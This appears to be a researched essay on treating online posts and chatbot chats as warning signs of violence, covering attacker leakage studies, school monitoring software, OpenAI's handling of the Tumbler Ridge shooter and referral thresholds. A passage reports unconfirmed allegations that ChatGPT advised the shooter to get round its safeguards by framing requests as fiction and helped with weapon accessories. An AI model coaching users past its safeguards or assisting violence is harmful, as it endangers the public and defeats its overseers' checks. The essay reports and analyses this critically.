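Where courts and elections work, they make mass detention on the Xinjiang model very unlikely and make it possible to reverse lesser abuses. They do not stop a majority from outlawing a peaceful gathering, and police who already have cameras and a face database can enforce the ban very quickly. Hungary's parliament only had to amend the rules for a system its police already used. If the government had first needed to buy and install a facial recognition system, opponents would have had more time to object.

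## Online posts and chatbot conversations as warning signs

People sometimes state their intentions outright in writing, to a friend, an online audience or a chatbot, whereas an officer has to infer intent from camera footage, booking records and arrest files. Schools, social media companies and AI companies now use software to scan such text and pass some of what it finds to the police.

### How often attackers disclose their plans

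Researchers use the word "leakage" for telling a third party about an intention to harm someone. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, looked for leakage among 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Seventy-nine of them, or 46.5 per cent, had disclosed an intention to do harm. Of these, 35 had mentioned a shooting and 44 had talked about violence more generally.

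Software would have missed most of these disclosures. Fifty-two of the 79 attackers spoke in person, often to a colleague or partner, and only ten disclosed online. The online share is probably higher today, since the study goes back to 1966. But even if all ten were among the 101 attackers from 1999 onwards, they would make up only about one in ten of that group. Young attackers were much more likely to tell someone. Eighteen of the 21 aged 20 or under had done so, as had 12 of the 13 who attacked schools.

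*Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), a report by the US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center, covers 180 people who carried out attacks between 2016 and 2020. Three-quarters had behaved or communicated in ways that worried someone. Forty-two, or 23 per cent, had posted something concerning online, including threats, suicidal messages and posts about earlier shootings. Few of those who threatened the people they later attacked said where or when they would strike.

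Some disclosures also come too late to help. The man who murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 had long posted hateful messages, but *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* counts only his last post, published about a minute before the attack, as leakage. The Christchurch mosque attacker shared his plans in the days and hours before his attack.

Disclosure seems to help people stop attacks. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* compared 149 averted plots with 80 completed shootings and found that disclosure was significantly more common among the averted plots. Part of that difference is built into the comparison, because police usually learn of a plot when the plotter talks. Someone who plans an attack, tells nobody and gives up appears in neither group.

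### From attackers to people who write threats

The 46.5 per cent figure describes people who attacked, and it limits a screening system's sensitivity. A police officer reading a threat needs to know the system's precision, which is the share of people making such threats who go on to attack.

Threats can be common among attackers and still be a poor way to identify them. Suppose, for illustration, that a country of 100 million people has ten mass attackers a year, half of whom write a threat beforehand, and that one harmless person in 1,000 writes something equally alarming as a joke, in anger or in a story. Harmless people would then write about 100,000 threats and attackers five, so about one threat in 20,000 would come from an attacker. If all ten attackers wrote threats, the proportion would rise only to one in 10,000. If half of them did but only one harmless person in 100,000 wrote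 such things, it would be about one in 200. Precision, the share of threats that come from attackers, therefore depends mostly on how many harmless people write threats, which studies of attackers alone don't measure.

Some evidence on how often threats lead to attacks comes from schools. Many American schools have threat assessment teams, in which staff investigate a threat, judge how serious it is and decide what to do. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (2026) tracked 14,126 cases in Florida. An attack followed in 1,533 of them, or 10.9 per cent, but only 38 cases, about one in 370, involved a serious injury. According to a University of Virginia summary of an earlier study in Virginia, students tried to carry out 62 of 1,865 threats and seriously injured no one.

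The teams' judgements had some predictive value. In Florida, attacks followed about a third of the threats that teams judged serious and fewer than a tenth of those they judged fleeting. These rates are far higher than a stadium could expect, because the teams counted attacks of every severity and assessed known pupils whose classmates and teachers they could question. The teams also acted on what they learned, so the figures do not show how many pupils would have attacked otherwise.

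### How software reads text

The simplest screening software searches for words on a list. It is cheap and fast, but it cannot distinguish a pupil who writes "kill" in an essay on *Macbeth* from one who is making a threat. A trained classifier scores new text by its resemblance to examples that people have labelled. A large language model, the kind of software that runs chatbots, can use the context of a whole conversation to assess whether the writer is joking, writing a novel or planning an attack. Operators often combine these methods and send the highest-scoring cases to human reviewers.

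Better text analysis can help only if people who go on to offend write differently from those who don't. *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* (Brown, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared the posts of 26 people convicted of right-wing extremist offences with those of 48 people who held similar views but had no such conviction. Hateful and ideological posts did not distinguish the offenders, and in the statistical models they were slightly more associated with the people who had not been convicted. The offenders talked more about violent action, weapons and logistics, including how to avoid the police.

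That finding is useful for designing filters, because one that looks for hateful opinions would flag many people and miss the distinction that matters. But about a third of the people in the study were offenders, a far higher proportion than on any real platform. Brown and colleagues warned against using their model to identify dangerous individuals and recommended it only for deciding which material to examine first.

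Published error rates are rare. According to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), companies that monitor pupils' accounts don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so the public learns of them only when a school district keeps count. The district of Lawrence, Kansas, counted more than 1,200 incidents flagged by its supplier, Gaggle, in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. Gaggle also flagged photography pupils for nudity, and the pupils cleared themselves by showing staff their own copies of the pictures.

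A precision of just over one-third is high compared with most systems described so far. But the alerts covered self-harm, nudity and other concerns as well as violence, and staff counted an alert as an "issue" whenever they thought the matter deserved attention. Precision for planned attacks must have been far lower. Lawrence officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but nobody can check that claim without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

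Companies that monitor pupils online use human review less often than their assurances might suggest. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 such companies. Ten reported using AI to flag pupils, but only six reported having people check the flags. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock, and two offered a crisis service whose staff could contact the police at their own discretion.

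### What happened to the children

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican, wrote in a school chat that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

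The software correctly identified the words as being about killing. The people who received the alert could have considered the rest of the chat and the girl herself, but a state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The law is meant to keep principals from hiding real threats, but it also removes a step at which someone might have recognised a stupid joke. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment".

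Milder cases are more typical. CNA (2026), a US research organisation, reported that 84 per cent of pupils in Virginia and 90 per cent in Florida stayed at their own schools after threat assessments, but 43 per cent in Virginia and 26 per cent in Florida received out-of-school suspensions.

Alerts can also lead to involuntary psychiatric examinations. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts to the school safety programme over four years led to 72 of them. Some of those children may have been in grave danger, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember the experience as traumatic, not as help. In Lawrence, pupils have sued the school district over what they call "drag-net searches" carried out without suspicion, as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*.

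Harsh responses may also make future warnings rarer. Peterson and colleagues found that attackers who disclosed their plans were more likely to have been suicidal or to have received counselling, and they interpreted many disclosures as cries for help. They argued that punishment could worsen the person's crisis and teach others to keep quiet. Their data cannot test this, because everyone in the study went on to attack, but the possibility gives schools a practical reason to respond gently to a first threat.

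### Tumbler Ridge: what OpenAI knew

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound. Five of the victims were pupils at the local secondary school. Eight months earlier OpenAI had closed the attacker's account with its chatbot, ChatGPT, because of violent content.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers closed the account for breaking the company's rules, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a police referral.

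ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that the suspect's conversations had described violent scenarios and that employees had discussed whether to alert the authorities. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* states that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, and that some wanted to contact the Canadian police before company leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that has publicly pressed OpenAI to disclose more, so it is not a neutral source. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack.

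The company then found that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who returned had missed it. Closing the first account had therefore protected nobody. It ended OpenAI's view of the conversations that had worried its staff and left the user free to start again on ChatGPT or another service.

Later reports were more damaging to the company. In September the US magazine Mother Jones published what it said were extracts from the attacker's chats. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (Canadian Press, 2026) summarised allegations that the chatbot had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised the user to get round its safeguards by presenting violent requests as fiction. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot's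 advice as "Just be clever about it." In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another report that the chatbot had helped with weapon accessories and engaged in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting.

These remain allegations, and The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) noted that the Mother Jones article did not disclose its sources. If they are true, the later chats took place after the June ban, presumably on the second account, and OpenAI missed a second and perhaps clearer warning. The chats would also show a limit of screening by text, since a user who presents a plan as a short story produces the same kind of writing as thousands of people who are only writing fiction.

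### Was the decision reasonable in June 2025?

Hindsight distorts this case, as it did Salman Abedi's walk through the station in Manchester. At the time, reviewers knew the account as one of many that described violence, and the right decision depended on how many others looked the same. Suppose one of 1,000 such accounts belonged to a future attacker. Under the illustrative values used for the expected-cost rule, that chance would easily justify a conversation but fall well short of justifying detention.

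OpenAI's threshold was closer to the one for detention. O'Leary's letter implies that reviewers had looked for a target, a means and a time, because the company has since relaxed its criteria to include users who do not discuss them. In 2023 the National Threat Assessment Center had advised against waiting for a threat that names the target, place and time, because few of the attackers who made threats said where or when they would strike. That earlier advice is the basis for the strongest criticism of OpenAI's decision, which does not rely on hindsight.

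The center, however, was addressing schools, employers and police forces that know the person and can offer counselling or a visit from someone the person trusts. OpenAI had few options between closing an account and calling the police in a foreign country. In a statement to the Globe and Mail, which Edelson quotes, the company argued that referring users too readily could cause a young person "distress" if officers arrived unannounced. That harm is real, and for most of the imagined 1,000 users it would be the only effect of a referral.

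Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police might have found no grounds to act, or they might have combined the chats with what other people had noticed, as MI5 could have done with Abedi's travel. Court documents described in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns* show that the shooter's interest in firearms extended beyond the chatbot. In October 2026, a 30-year-old man from Washington state was facing a conspiracy charge over the attack, according to *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026). If prosecutors prove the charge, someone besides the attacker may have been able to give a warning.

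### What the company and governments changed

O'Leary wrote two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers, and promised several changes:

- Reviewers may refer a user to the police even if the chats contain no target, means or timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases.
- OpenAI will set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It will improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.
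- ChatGPT will direct people in distress to help in their own region.

O'Leary said that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had closed in June 2025. The company had begun revising those criteria several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. O'Leary did not say whether anyone had reviewed accounts closed under the old criteria, which would have been the obvious way to find this one in time.

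OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, explains that automated systems can pick up signs of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance", so reviewers read flagged activity in context and then dismiss it, escalate it or act on it. Users can appeal against a ban, but an appeal is less useful to someone OpenAI has reported to the police, because officers may respond before it is decided.

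Further restrictions followed in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a small website's summary of the company's announcement, ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. It will also be more cautious with anyone whose recent chats show warning signs. OpenAI is working to apply the stricter limits to users its software classifies as under 18, even if nothing in their chats suggests violence. These rules barely affect harmless users, who might get a vaguer answer for a history essay, so it is reasonable to apply them to many people on weak evidence.

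The governments have mostly responded by pressuring OpenAI. The February commitments were not legally binding. In July, British Columbia was considering legal action against the company (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). After the Mother Jones article, the federal government expressed concern, while the journalist behind the article was still waiting for answers from the company (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

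### How many users the companies report

OpenAI said in October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI plans regular reports from 2027. The figures in its *Trust & transparency* and on the transparency page of Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, look similar but measure different things.

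| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200 | July–September 2026 | Referrals that OpenAI made to law enforcement | Rijo |
| 28 | January–June 2026 | Emergency requests from governments to OpenAI for user data | OpenAI |
| 126,597 | January–June 2026 | OpenAI's reports of suspected child exploitation to a US clearing house | OpenAI |
| 11.4 million | January–June 2026 | Accounts that Anthropic banned for any breach of its terms | Anthropic |

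Two hundred referrals in three months is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. If there were 500 million, OpenAI referred about one in 2.5 million, equivalent to one spectator for every 31 full stadiums of 80,000 people. Even if every referral was mistaken, the false-positive rate would be far below anything a stadium screening system could achieve. The referrals' precision and sensitivity can't be calculated, because OpenAI did not disclose what the police found and nobody knows how many dangerous users it passed over.

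A violent conversation is usually lawful, and its importance depends on what the user will do next. Images of child abuse, by contrast, are illegal in themselves, so a reviewer can confirm a violation by looking at the file.

*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a report on a South Korean news site, describes a case in which OpenAI reported a ChatGPT user to the FBI. The user, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He recorded the places she visited, described waiting for her in a car park, and claimed to have bought guns. The FBI alerted local police. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring.

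His lawyer said he had owned no guns. The guilty plea does not establish whether he intended to carry out the plan, so it is unclear whether the arrest saved a woman's life. But he had named a victim, a method and a deadline, which would have met even OpenAI's old criteria. Cases like Tumbler Ridge, in which someone repeatedly returns to violent themes without naming a date or a place, are harder.

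### Thresholds, confidentiality and people in distress

Lowering the threshold would catch more of those cases, but reviewers would also read more private conversations. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and a former reviewer quoted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* compared the work to reading people's diaries. The same article describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the volume of disturbing messages. If OpenAI flagged ten times as many users without hiring more reviewers, each case would get less thought, and the serious ones might wait longer.

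Users who expect to be reported to the police may also stop confiding in the chatbot. Some would then miss a conversation that might have calmed them, and the company would get no warning. Therapists face a similar dilemma, and many American states permit or require them to break confidentiality to protect an identifiable victim. But a therapist knows the patient, while an OpenAI reviewer sees text from a stranger who may be writing fiction. That is a reason for OpenAI to set a higher threshold for reporting than a therapist's, or to take a milder step before going to the police.

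Suicidal people complicate any rule for reporting users. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, the company steered users who wanted to hurt themselves towards help, while reviewers could report those who posed an imminent threat to others. Peterson and colleagues' findings suggest that the two groups overlap, since many attackers were suicidal before they attacked. For someone in both groups, a visit from a crisis worker might do more good than one from an armed officer, and could happen on weaker evidence. Few companies can arrange such visits in every country where they have users, but governments could give them somewhere other than the police to send these cases.

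### Visitors to the 2026 World Cup

Governments also read what travellers post online. The men's football World Cup took place in the United States, Canada and Mexico in June and July 2026, and many foreign supporters needed a US visa. Since 2019 the State Department has required most visa applicants to list the social media accounts they have used in the previous five years. The rule applies to all kinds of travel and was not designed for the tournament.

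Supporters from 42 mostly wealthy countries could visit without a visa after completing a short online form, where listing social media accounts was optional. In December 2025 US Customs and Border Protection proposed making this compulsory. It is unclear whether the requirement took effect before the tournament, or how many ticket-holders were refused by officers because of their posts.

In 2017 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security examined early trials of social media screening for people seeking to enter the country and found that the department had not set criteria for judging whether they worked, which is a reason to doubt that good results exist. Even a full count of refusals would not show whether screening works, because an officer who turns a supporter away over an angry post never finds out what the supporter would have done at the match.
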